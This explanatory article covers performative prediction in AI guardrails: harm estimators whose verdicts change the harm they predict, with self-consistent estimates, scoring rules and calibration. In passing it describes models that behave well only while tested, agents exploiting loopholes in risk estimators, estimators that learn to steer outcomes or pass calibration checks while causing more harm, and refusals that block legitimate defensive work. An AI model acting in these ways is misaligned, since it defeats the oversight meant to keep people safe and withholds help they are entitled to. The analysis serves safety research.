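# Performative prediction in AI guardrails: when a harm estimator's verdicts change the harm they predict

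## What is a harm estimator, and how can its verdict change what it predicts?

A harm estimator is a model that gives the probability, or an upper bound on the probability, that a request to an AI system or an action the system is about to take will lead to a specified harm. A guardrail consists of a harm estimator and a rule that turns its estimate into a verdict: approve, warn, refuse, or pass the request to a weaker model. The simplest rule refuses when the estimated harm probability, q, is at or above a threshold, C, and approves otherwise. With C = 0.10, the guardrail approves a request with q = 0.03 and refuses one with q = 0.30.

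The verdict affects what the user does next. A user acts on the answer after an approval, but may give up, reword the request or look elsewhere after a refusal. These responses affect whether the harm occurs, so a verdict based on the estimate can help cause or prevent the predicted harm. This makes it unclear what a correct estimate would be.

### Estimating harm one request at a time

Developers usually look for dangerous behaviour by testing a model before they release it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for adding a guardrail because such tests are spot checks. They can reveal problems, but passing them does not show that the model is safe. Conditions after release may differ, attackers may think of something the testers did not, and the model may recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. A guardrail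 instead judges each request or action in context, as it comes up.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a guardrail could compute. It treats harm as a yes-or-no event, H, and does not specify what counts as harm. The developer does not have to write down a safety rule, but the method needs a process that produces data about harm, and the paper leaves building that process to future work.

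They explain the central idea with a committee. Each member is wise and holds a theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the available data equally well, one is correct, and nobody knows which. Someone proposes an action, and each member estimates the probability that it will end in harm. The committee could average these estimates with equal weights, which works well enough when most members agree with the one who is right. But if four of five members say 1% and the fifth says 40%, the average is 8.8%, and a guardrail with a 10% threshold approves the action. If the fifth member's theory is correct, that action has a 40% chance of harm.

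Using the highest estimate removes this danger. As long as one member of the committee is right, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest estimate, so any action that passes on that estimate is below the threshold. However, a single member who greatly overestimates harm can block every action. Real theories are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues weigh each by its posterior probability, which is proportional to how plausible the theory was beforehand multiplied by how well it accounts for the data. The guardrail then uses the "most cautious yet still plausible" theory, and under certain conditions the resulting estimate is a provable upper bound on the true probability of harm. Excess caution remains an open problem, because some simple theories that fit any amount of data may still classify harmless actions as harmful.

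The safeguards that companies ran in 2026 have a narrower task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system with two stages. A fast classifier flags content about biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics, then a second model classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if its category is high-risk. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier on a written set of rules about biology. When the classifier is triggered, a less capable model answers instead. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained version cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

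Both systems, as their makers describe them, sort content by kind. "This response explains how to grow a toxin" is already true or false when the classifier reads the response, whatever the user does next. But "This request will end in harm with probability 0.30" is a claim about the future, which the guardrail's own verdict can affect. A classifier's block still affects the user, so the deployed systems are useful evidence of how verdicts affect people.

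### Predictions that change their own outcome

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued as early as 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Machine learning researchers mostly ignored this problem until recently, because the field's standard theory assumes that the model does not affect the process that generates the data.

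Some predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning they make themselves more likely to come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The site displays the video prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Other predictions are self-defeating, meaning they make themselves less likely to come true. For example, when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier.

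The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His main illustration is an invented bank in 1932 that is sound but rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and within two days the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. His definition is stricter than the usual one today, because it requires the prophecy to be false at first and to become true through the behaviour it provokes. He mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

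Merton's depositors all heard the rumour, but a prediction can also affect someone who never sees it, through a decision based on it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, the repayments become harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. A guardrail is closer to this case, because its users normally see the verdict but not q.

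### From verdict to outcome

Suppose a user asks an AI model for working code that exploits a known flaw in office software. Let the harm event H be that someone uses the flaw to break into a computer system within thirty days. The user might be a criminal, or a security engineer who wants to prove to a reluctant manager that the flaw is worth fixing.

The verdict directly determines whether the user gets the code. Withholding it can also hinder defenders, who use proof-of-concept exploits to find out which flaws attackers could really exploit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for such an exploit under its ordinary safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a configuration for vetted defenders. The verdict's other effects occur through people and data, in four ways.

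A verdict can change the harm it predicts by changing the user's beliefs. A user may take an approval as a sign that the request is safe or permitted, and then take less care with the result. If the request concerns a security flaw, a user may take a refusal as a sign that the flaw is serious, which could prompt an engineer to patch it sooner or a criminal to pursue it. Merton began from a related principle, taken from the sociologist W. I. Thomas, that people respond to what a situation means to them, at times more than to its objective features. How strongly users read verdicts this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for approvals, warnings and refusals.

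The user's next action can change the outcome even if no belief changes. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what a person can do after a block. With automatic switching on, a weaker model answers in the same conversation, and the user can return to the stronger one at any time. According to the page, editing the earlier message before retrying often helps. With switching off, the conversation pauses until the user edits the message or manually sends it to a weaker model. A person with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply for a verification programme. A refused user can also pursue the same aim through other companies' models, search engines or forums. This is called displacement, and the harm then depends on how good the other route is. The request can also come from an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues list as an unsolved problem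 how to ensure that an agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Third parties react as well. If an account reaches certain risk thresholds in OpenAI's monitoring systems, the company may review it, watch it more closely, move it to a stricter blocking configuration, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Several flagged requests in one week can therefore determine what the same person can get help with the next. Restricting a criminal's account may prevent harm well beyond the flagged request, but restricting the engineer's may slow down months of defensive work. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool that will catch some valuable defensive uses.

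The remaining route is through training data, and it affects later requests more than the present one. Fybish and Susnjak describe lenders whose records come to contain only the loans that a model approved, so nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, once a guardrail refuses the exploit request, nobody observes what an approval would have led to. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. Such reports fill the gap unevenly, because a criminal whom the classifier let through has no reason to write in, unlike an engineer whom it blocked.

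### Wrong, or made wrong

An estimate can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the verdict's effect on harm. Suppose the estimator assigns the exploit request a high q because its training data list the flaw as present in every version of the software, when only an abandoned version has it. The estimate is too high whatever the guardrail does with it, and better data would correct it.

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew a distinction between private and public predictions that separates such errors from the effects of the prediction itself. Only a public prediction can change the course of events. We can therefore ask whether a prediction would have been right if kept private, and whether it was right once made public. The rumour about Merton's bank would have been false if kept private, but it came true once it spread. A forecast that a hospital patient will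 soon be readmitted can instead make itself false. In a case that Fybish and Susnjak discuss, the forecast leads the hospital to arrange follow-up care, which keeps the patient well, so a prediction that would have been true turns out false.

More data of the same kind does not correct these errors and may entrench them. When a rumour causes a bank to fail, the failure looks like evidence for the rumour. Merton called this a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. Fybish and Susnjak describe a medical version in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. Anyone who scored the two hospital models on outcomes alone would find the mortality model accurate because a patient died and the readmission model inaccurate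 because a patient stayed well.

### Two probabilities for one request

For the exploit request, let h_A be the probability of harm if the guardrail approves it, and h_R the probability if the guardrail refuses. Each includes the verdict's direct and indirect effects. Suppose h_A = 0.30 and h_R = 0.05. Some risk remains after a refusal because a determined criminal may get the code elsewhere, and an engineer without a demonstration may patch the flaw too late.

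A single probability that this request ends in harm is ambiguous, because the probability is 0.30 if the guardrail approves the request and 0.05 if it refuses. An estimator trained on past cases, half of which the guardrail had refused, would learn roughly the average, 0.175, which is wrong for both. One number could be correct for both only if h_A and h_R were equal, and then the guardrail would have no purpose, because refusing would prevent no harm.

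The committee of Bengio and colleagues estimates the probability that following an action would lead to harm, which corresponds to h_A. This is a natural choice when blocking an agent's action means that it does not happen. But it leaves out h_R, which matters when a person makes the request, because a refused request can still lead to harm.

Whether q is self-defeating or self-fulfilling depends on which of the two probabilities is larger. In the exploit case, a high q triggers a refusal, which lowers the risk, so the estimate is self-defeating. But suppose someone asks how to come off a sedative gradually at home. The chance of serious harm is 2% if the model explains a careful schedule and 8% if it refuses, because some refused users will stop abruptly. With a refusal threshold of 5%, an estimate of 8% triggers a refusal, which makes the risk 8%, so the estimate is self-fulfilling. Whether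 an estimate can, in general, remain accurate after the guardrail acts on it is a separate mathematical question.

A useful harm forecast will therefore often look wrong. Suppose the estimator gives q = 0.30 for each of a thousand requests like the exploit request, and that this is the correct probability of harm if the request is approved. Approving them all would lead to about 300 break-ins. The guardrail refuses them all, and about 50 break-ins occur, so the refusals prevent about 250. Comparing the forecast of 300 with the 50 that occurred would make the estimator appear to have exaggerated the risk sixfold.

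But the same record could come from an estimator that was wrong. If h_A had been 0.05 all along, there would still have been about 50 cases of harm among a thousand refused requests, and the refusals would have prevented none. We can't tell from the refused requests alone which of the two happened.

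## Can a harm estimate still be true after the system has acted on it?

Even an estimator with exact values for h_A and h_R would report a single number, q. The reaction function, g, gives the true probability of harm, g(q), once the guardrail has acted on q and people have responded. An estimate is self-consistent if it is still correct then, meaning g(q) = q. For example, if an estimate of 0.04 leads to an approval and 4% of such approvals end in harm, then 0.04 is self-consistent. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of g.

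Some requests have one self-consistent harm estimate, meaning one that stays true after the system acts on it, while others have two or none. Economists debated a version of this problem long before AI guardrails existed.

### The dispute over public forecasts

In 1928, Morgenstern thought that the problem affected predictions about social life in general and that economic theory and statistics could not solve it. In one of his examples, Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train and can either travel to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects him in Dover, Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the reasoning never ends. If someone published a forecast of Holmes's station, Moriarty would wait there and Holmes would choose the other one.

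Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* and argued that a correct public prediction is possible in principle, even though publishing it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about elections, where a forecast can draw voters towards the likely winner or towards the underdog.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Voters sympathise with underdogs, so every point a published forecast gives the candidate above 50% lowers the candidate's actual share by half a point. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 55%, and a forecast of 55% produces 57.5%. But if the pollster publishes a forecast of about 56.7%, the candidate wins about 56.7% and the forecast is right.

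Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to explain why such a number must exist. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal from bottom left to top right contains every forecast that comes true. The reaction function is a line from the left edge to the right edge that starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. The line must touch the diagonal somewhere if the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

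Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a correct public forecast may exist even though no forecaster can find it. To find it, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the election example, if voters react twice as strongly as the pollster thinks, the forecast of 56.7% produces a result of 53.3%. Palacio-Vera also finds that a public forecast can be correct even if a correct private one is impossible, when people fully believe the forecast and copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run.

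Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, John D. Barrow of the University of Sussex also argued that Simon's proof was invalid because the theorem behind it does not apply to discrete things such as choices. That objection matters little for a large electorate, where one voter's change of mind barely moves the vote share, but it matters a great deal for a guardrail that either approves or refuses.

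### Four kinds of request

If users respond to the verdict and never see q, the reaction function of a guardrail with a threshold has only two values:

g(q) = h_A if q < C

g(q) = h_R if q ≥ C

A self-consistent estimate must therefore equal h_A or h_R. The value h_A is self-consistent if it is below C, because reporting it then leads to approval. The value h_R is self-consistent if it is at or above C, because reporting it then leads to refusal. With C = 0.10, this gives four kinds of request.

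| Kind of request | h_A | h_R | Self-consistent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal works | 0.20 | 0.02 | None |
| Refusal backfires | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 (approve) and 0.14 (refuse) |
| Low risk either way | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 (approve) |
| High risk either way | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 (refuse) |

When refusal works, every possible estimate is wrong. An estimate below 0.10 leads to approval, after which the risk is 0.20, and an estimate of 0.10 or more leads to refusal, after which the risk is 0.02. An estimate of exactly 0.10 has the smallest error, but it is still five times the resulting risk. Better data would not help, because the estimator already has both probabilities. The exploit request, with h_A = 0.30 and h_R = 0.05, also has no correct estimate. In general, no self-consistent estimate exists when h_R < C ≤ h_A. Guardrails exist to handle these requests, in which refusal turns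 an unacceptable risk into an acceptable one.

When refusing a request makes harm more likely, two different estimates can both be correct. If the estimator reports 0.06, the guardrail approves and 6% of such requests end in harm. If it reports 0.14, the guardrail refuses and 14% do. Each estimate matches the outcomes that follow it, but the higher one leads to 80 more cases of harm per thousand requests. The question about coming off a sedative worked the same way. The system therefore needs a rule other than accuracy for choosing between such estimates.

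When the risk is low whether the guardrail approves or refuses, 0.03 is the only self-consistent estimate. Refusing would reduce the risk slightly, to 0.02, but if the estimator reported 0.02, the guardrail would approve and the risk would be 0.03. This error is harmless because the guardrail approves at either estimate.

When the risk is high either way, a refusal halves it but leaves it above the threshold, perhaps because users can easily get the same help elsewhere. An estimate of 0.30 correctly predicts the risk if the guardrail approves, but the guardrail refuses, and the risk becomes 0.15. An estimate of 0.15 also leads to a refusal and remains correct, but it doesn't show how much the refusal changed the risk. The only self-consistent estimate would still be 0.15 if h_A were 0.90 and refusing prevented a great deal of harm, or if h_A were 0.12 and refusing increased the risk.

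### Why not remove the jump?

The 1954 result requires a continuous reaction function, so it does not apply when refusal works. The function then drops from 0.20 to 0.02 at the threshold, and no estimate equals the harm that results from it. A developer could make the function continuous by replacing the threshold with a gradual rule. For example, the guardrail could allow every request with q at or below 0.05, refuse every request with q at or above 0.15, and refuse at random in between, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1.

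A self-consistent estimate must now exist, and it is about 0.104. At that value the guardrail refuses about 54% of identical requests and approves the rest. A thousand requests lead to about 104 cases of harm, compared with 20 if the guardrail refused them all and 200 if it approved them all. The developer has made the estimate true, but the guardrail loses almost half of the protection that refusing every request would provide.

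### Stable and optimal models

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered a single published forecast. A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each case, and developers often retrain it when the data change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework for studying this setting and founded the field.

They describe a model by its parameters, θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying the model leads to a distribution of cases and outcomes, D(θ). The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that result from its own deployment:

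PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data used to score them. A model can therefore lower its risk by predicting the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the data so that it is easier to predict, which they call steering.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model would do better. Retraining a stable model on that data therefore gives back the same model.

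Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal predictions with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the coin's chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of whatever chance the model predicts. A prediction of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance 60% + 15% = 75%. The optimal prediction, which has the lowest average squared error, is about 83%, and it makes the true chance about 77%. This prediction is too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Its average squared error is about 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable prediction.

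Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can test for stability using only data from the deployed model. Showing that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative, each on the data that the alternative would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it, even if a better model exists. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

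### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the "earth mover's distance" between the distributions they produce is at most ε times that distance. The earth mover's distance is the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. The strong convexity of the loss, γ, is its minimum upward curvature as the model changes. When γ is large, the data pin down the best model firmly. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. When β is small, a shift in the data can move the best model only a little.

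Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.6, less than 8% of the original distance remains after five rounds. Retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth, or if ε is too large. When performativity is weak, the stable model may also be good enough, because every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

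A threshold breaks the condition. When refusal works, raising q from 0.0999 to 0.1001 reduces the risk from 0.20 to 0.02. An even smaller step across the threshold causes the same drop, so no finite ε is large enough. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is always 1 if the prediction is below one half and always 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

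A guardrail could behave similarly if its developers retrained it only on the latest outcomes. After a period of approvals, 20% of the requests have ended in harm, so the next version estimates 0.20 and refuses. After a period of refusals, 2% have ended in harm, so the following version estimates 0.02 and approves. This assumes the developers can observe harm after a refusal, which they often cannot. When refusing causes more harm than approving, retraining this way would keep whichever verdict the guardrail started with.

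### Outcome performativity

The general framework allows a model to change everything about the data, including which cases arise. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a special case that suits a guardrail better. In this case, called outcome performativity, a prediction or decision affects the outcome of a case but not the case itself. The paper's main example is a school system that predicts each student's chance of graduating. The prediction can lead to extra help, which can change whether the student graduates, but it does not alter the student's past test scores.

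They write the probability of the outcome as p*(x, ŷ), where x is the case and ŷ is the decision. For a guardrail, x is the request, ŷ is the verdict and the outcome is harm, so p*(x, approve) is h_A and p*(x, refuse) is h_R. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes an even narrower model from other studies, in which a prediction affects the outcome only if it misclassifies the case. That model would not suit a guardrail, because correct refusals also change what happens.

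Outcome performativity fits a single request better than months of use. Users who learn what a guardrail refuses may reword their next request, which changes the input x. Kim and Perdomo exclude such strategic changes from their model.

This restriction lets Kim and Perdomo separate forecasting an outcome from steering it. They propose first learning how the outcome depends on both the case and the decision, then choosing a decision according to a stated loss. A guardrail with estimates of both h_A and h_R could, for example, compare the harm a refusal would prevent with the legitimate work it would block. If its operators later gave legitimate work more weight, they could change the decision rule without retraining the estimator. Kim and Perdomo prove that a fairly simple model can support such choices even if p* is extremely complicated, as long as the losses and the competing decision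 rules are simple.

### Calibrated predictions can be bad ones

An estimator is calibrated if harm follows 10% of the requests it scores 0.10, 30% of those it scores 0.30, and so on. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can always find predictions that are calibrated, to any desired accuracy, after people have reacted to them. The proof assumes outcome performativity but does not require the reactions to be continuous. Perdomo notes that earlier convergence results excluded thresholds, which schools commonly use to decide which students get extra attention.

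In each round of learning, the algorithm makes a prediction, observes the outcome, and adjusts its later predictions so that overestimates and underestimates cancel out, both overall and within chosen groups of cases. The final predictor applies a prediction rule picked at random from these rounds. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

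Perdomo gives an example in which calibration requires this randomness. An event's true probability is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single prediction can be correct, but a predictor that chooses at random between 50% and very slightly more is one point too low half the time and one point too high the other half, so the errors cancel. This predictor passes every calibration test that treats almost identical predictions almost identically.

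These predictions are also useless, because the event occurs about half the time and nobody can tell when. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A constant prediction of 0% would make the event occur 1% of the time, and a constant prediction of 100% would make it occur 99% of the time. Both would be slightly miscalibrated, but their average squared error would be only 0.01. If the event is a harm, squared error does not distinguish the prediction that almost always prevents it from the one that almost always causes it.

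The same trick works on a guardrail when refusing requests reduces harm. Suppose the estimator outputs a number just under 0.10 for a random 44% of such requests and exactly 0.10 for the rest. The guardrail approves the first group, and 20% of those requests end in harm. It refuses the second group, and 2% of those end in harm. Overall, about 10% of the requests end in harm, as estimated. A calibration check that rounded estimates to the nearest percentage point would find no error. Splitting the requests by verdict would reveal the problem, because the estimate was about 10% for both groups but the actual rates were 20% and 2%.

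A consistent guardrail would instead report h_A, 0.20, for every such request and refuse them all. Over a thousand requests, the random guardrail leads to about 100 cases of harm and the consistent one to 20. Yet the random guardrail would pass the calibration check, while the consistent one would appear to have overestimated the risk tenfold. A developer who chose on calibration alone would pick the random guardrail, which leads to five times as much harm.

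## Could training teach the estimator to prefer verdicts that make themselves true?

Some requests have two self-consistent estimates, meaning that either would prove accurate if the estimator reported it, and one can lead to far more harm than the other. Developers train estimators to be accurate, but a model can become more accurate by influencing outcomes as well as by learning to predict them better. If training rewards this influence, the estimator may learn to report numbers that make harm more likely, because near-certain harm is easy to predict.

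### The worry about oracles

AI safety researchers have discussed this problem mainly for oracle AI, a proposed system that answers questions but does not pursue goals of its own. An oracle looks safer than a system that acts because it affects the world only through its answers and developers can build it without long-term goals. A harm estimator is a narrow oracle that answers one question.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain that an oracle could still cause trouble by predicting that a company will soon go bankrupt. Investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true, as happened with the rumour about Merton's bank, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy then gets its full reward. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that in the worst case such a reward could threaten human existence, because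 dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

The worry also extends beyond purpose-built oracles. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats large language models as predictive models of the world, and developers can build harm estimators from such models.

### Incentive and ability

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse the problem with causal influence diagrams, which show a system's decision, its score and the things in between, with arrows from causes to effects. For a guardrail that developers score on what happens after its verdicts, the main chain is:

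estimate → verdict → harm → score

An estimator can learn to steer outcomes toward its own verdicts only if its score depends on whether harm occurs and its estimates can change whether harm occurs. The first condition creates a possible incentive to steer, and the second creates the ability. An earthquake forecaster would score better if the predicted earthquake happened, but it lacks the ability to cause one. If a guardrail's estimates are never scored, they can still affect harm, but scoring creates no incentive to steer.

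Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, apply the same method to ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The model's predictions cannot change those answers during training. After deployment, the model still acts as if its predictions had no influence on outcomes, even if they do. Another design, the counterfactual oracle, can influence outcomes through the answers people read, but it has no incentive to do so because it is scored only on answers nobody has read.

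Using these diagrams can lead us to overestimate incentives, because a path from harm to score shows only that an incentive could exist. Whether it does, and how strong it is, depends on the numerical values in the model.

### What accuracy scores reward

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. Log loss, a scoring rule developers use to train large language models, is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper, as long as the report does not affect the outcome.

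Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, when a report affects the probability it predicts, every strictly proper scoring rule can favor a report that isn't self-consistent, meaning one that doesn't match the probability it produces. For any value strictly between 0 and 1, the true probability can depend on the report in such a way that this value is the only self-consistent report, yet some other report scores better. This holds even if a change in the report always changes the true probability by less.

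A forecaster can improve its score by moving slightly away from a self-consistent estimate, in the direction that makes the outcome more predictable. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the move, while the gain from predictability grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger when the move is small enough.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that the best-scoring report is almost surely not self-consistent, under these conditions:

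- The scoring rule is strictly proper and twice differentiable.
- Nature draws the reaction function at random from smooth functions, meaning ones with continuous first and second derivatives.
- At each point, the function's value and slope have a joint probability density that never exceeds some fixed limit. No exact value or slope therefore has a positive probability.
- The report lies strictly between 0 and 1.

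A guardrail with a threshold violates the smoothness conditions. Its reaction function is flat on both sides of the threshold, so a small change in the estimate usually changes nothing, and the best-scoring report can be self-consistent, but it isn't always. Suppose h_A = 0.06, h_R = 0.02 and C = 0.10. The only self-consistent estimate is 0.06, which leads to approval and an expected log loss of about 0.227. If the estimator reports 0.10, the guardrail refuses, 2% of such requests end in harm, and the expected log loss falls to about 0.149. Training that fully optimised this score would favour the false report, and the guardrail would refuse requests that it should approve under its own rule.

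For smooth reactions, the theory also limits how wrong the best-scoring report can be:

error ≤ L_g · L_G / γ

The error is the distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones that follow. L_g is the most that the true probabilities can change per unit of change in the report. L_G is the greatest steepness of the honest forecaster's expected score as the probabilities change, and γ is that score's minimum curvature. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, a sharper version is:

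|q − g(q)| ≤ L_g · |q − ½|

The biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, where L_g is one fifth, reaches this limit exactly. Its best-scoring prediction is off by 6.7 percentage points, which is one fifth of the distance between 83.3% and 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear reaction functions. On average, the best-scoring report was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the self-consistent one. These were toy models, so the numbers don't measure how far a real estimator would go wrong.

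For a yes-or-no event such as H, developers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a different scoring rule, provided they know a finite limit on L_g. But any rule that does this makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might be much less accurate near 50% than near 67%. With three or more outcomes, such as no harm, minor harm and severe harm, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The two-outcome solution also does not apply to a threshold, because a threshold has no finite L_g.

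### When accuracy favours near-certain harm

Accuracy can also favour the more harmful of two self-consistent estimates. Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant asks to close a valve because a tank is overfilling. If the guardrail approves, there is a 6% chance of a spill, because the valve may stick. If it refuses, the chance is 97%, because nobody else reacts in time. With a threshold of 10%, an estimate of 6% leads to approval and an estimate of 97% leads to refusal, so both are self-consistent.

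When an estimate equals the true probability, h, its expected log loss is:

−[h ln h + (1 − h) ln(1 − h)]

| Estimate | Verdict | Spills per thousand requests | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Approve | 60 | 0.227 |
| 0.97 | Refuse | 970 | 0.135 |

The higher estimate scores better because only 3% of outcomes go against it, compared with 6% for the lower one. Accuracy training that accounts for the verdict's effect would therefore favour the higher estimate, even though it leads to 910 more spills per thousand requests. Squared error gives the same ranking, 0.029 against 0.056, and neither score penalises the spill itself.

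This example is extreme. The higher of two self-consistent estimates has the lower expected log loss only if it is closer to 100% than the lower one is to 0%. Since the chance of harm after approval is 6% here, the chance after refusal would have to be above 94%. With the earlier values of 0.06 for approval and 0.14 for refusal, the expected losses are 0.227 and 0.405, so the verdict that leads to less harm also has the lower loss. When harm is rare under either verdict, making outcomes more predictable usually means making harm rarer. The danger is greatest when an agent asks permission for an action that would prevent an accident.

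### Reporting both probabilities

A developer could ask the estimator for both h_A and h_R. Each would describe the outcome of a stated verdict, so the guardrail's choice would not make either false. But the estimator could still influence which verdict the guardrail chooses. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that also applies to guardrails.

Suppose the true probability of harm is h_A = 0.50 if the guardrail approves and h_R = 0.75 if it refuses, and the guardrail chooses whichever verdict has the lower reported probability. If the estimator reports both accurately, the guardrail approves and the expected log loss is 0.693. If the estimator instead reports 0.80 for approval, the guardrail refuses. Developers can then score only the estimate for refusal, which is accurate, and the expected log loss falls to 0.562. The false estimate for approval adds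 nothing to the loss because nobody observes what would have happened after an approval.

Hudson proposes having two estimators compete, each scored on its own accuracy minus its rival's. If a refusal makes the outcome easier to predict, both benefit equally and the difference between their accuracy scores does not change, so neither gains by steering the verdict. Each still gains by being more accurate than the other. Hudson proves that the decision maker can then identify the best option, although the main proof assumes that both estimators know the true probabilities. The estimators also have only a weak incentive to be honest about the option that the decision maker does not choose.

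### How training could find the incentive

An incentive matters only if the training process can respond to it. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its error, usually moves each estimate towards the observed outcome without calculating how a different estimate would have changed that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such methods lead to self-consistent predictions without favouring the one whose outcome is most predictable. Which one they reach depends on where they start.

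The result can still be unsafe. In the valve example, an estimator that starts at 50% keeps refusing and settles at 97%, although nothing in its training favoured a spill.

Hudson lists four ways a preference for predictable outcomes could arise even if gradient descent does not calculate how a prediction affects the outcome. A model may search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Selection between models, through training methods or economic competition, may favour those that steer outcomes. A model trained only on historical data may generalise badly when deployed with information that it can influence outcomes. Finally, developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent.

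Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effect of selection. They call an incentive revealed if a learner would learn to exploit it given unlimited training, and hidden if it would not. In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers centred on zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever the guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying on the next step, so a bad guess now makes the next prediction easier.

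Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Gradient descent still adjusted each learner only to reduce its current error, but large populations often learned to make the bad guess. More frequent replacement also made this more common.

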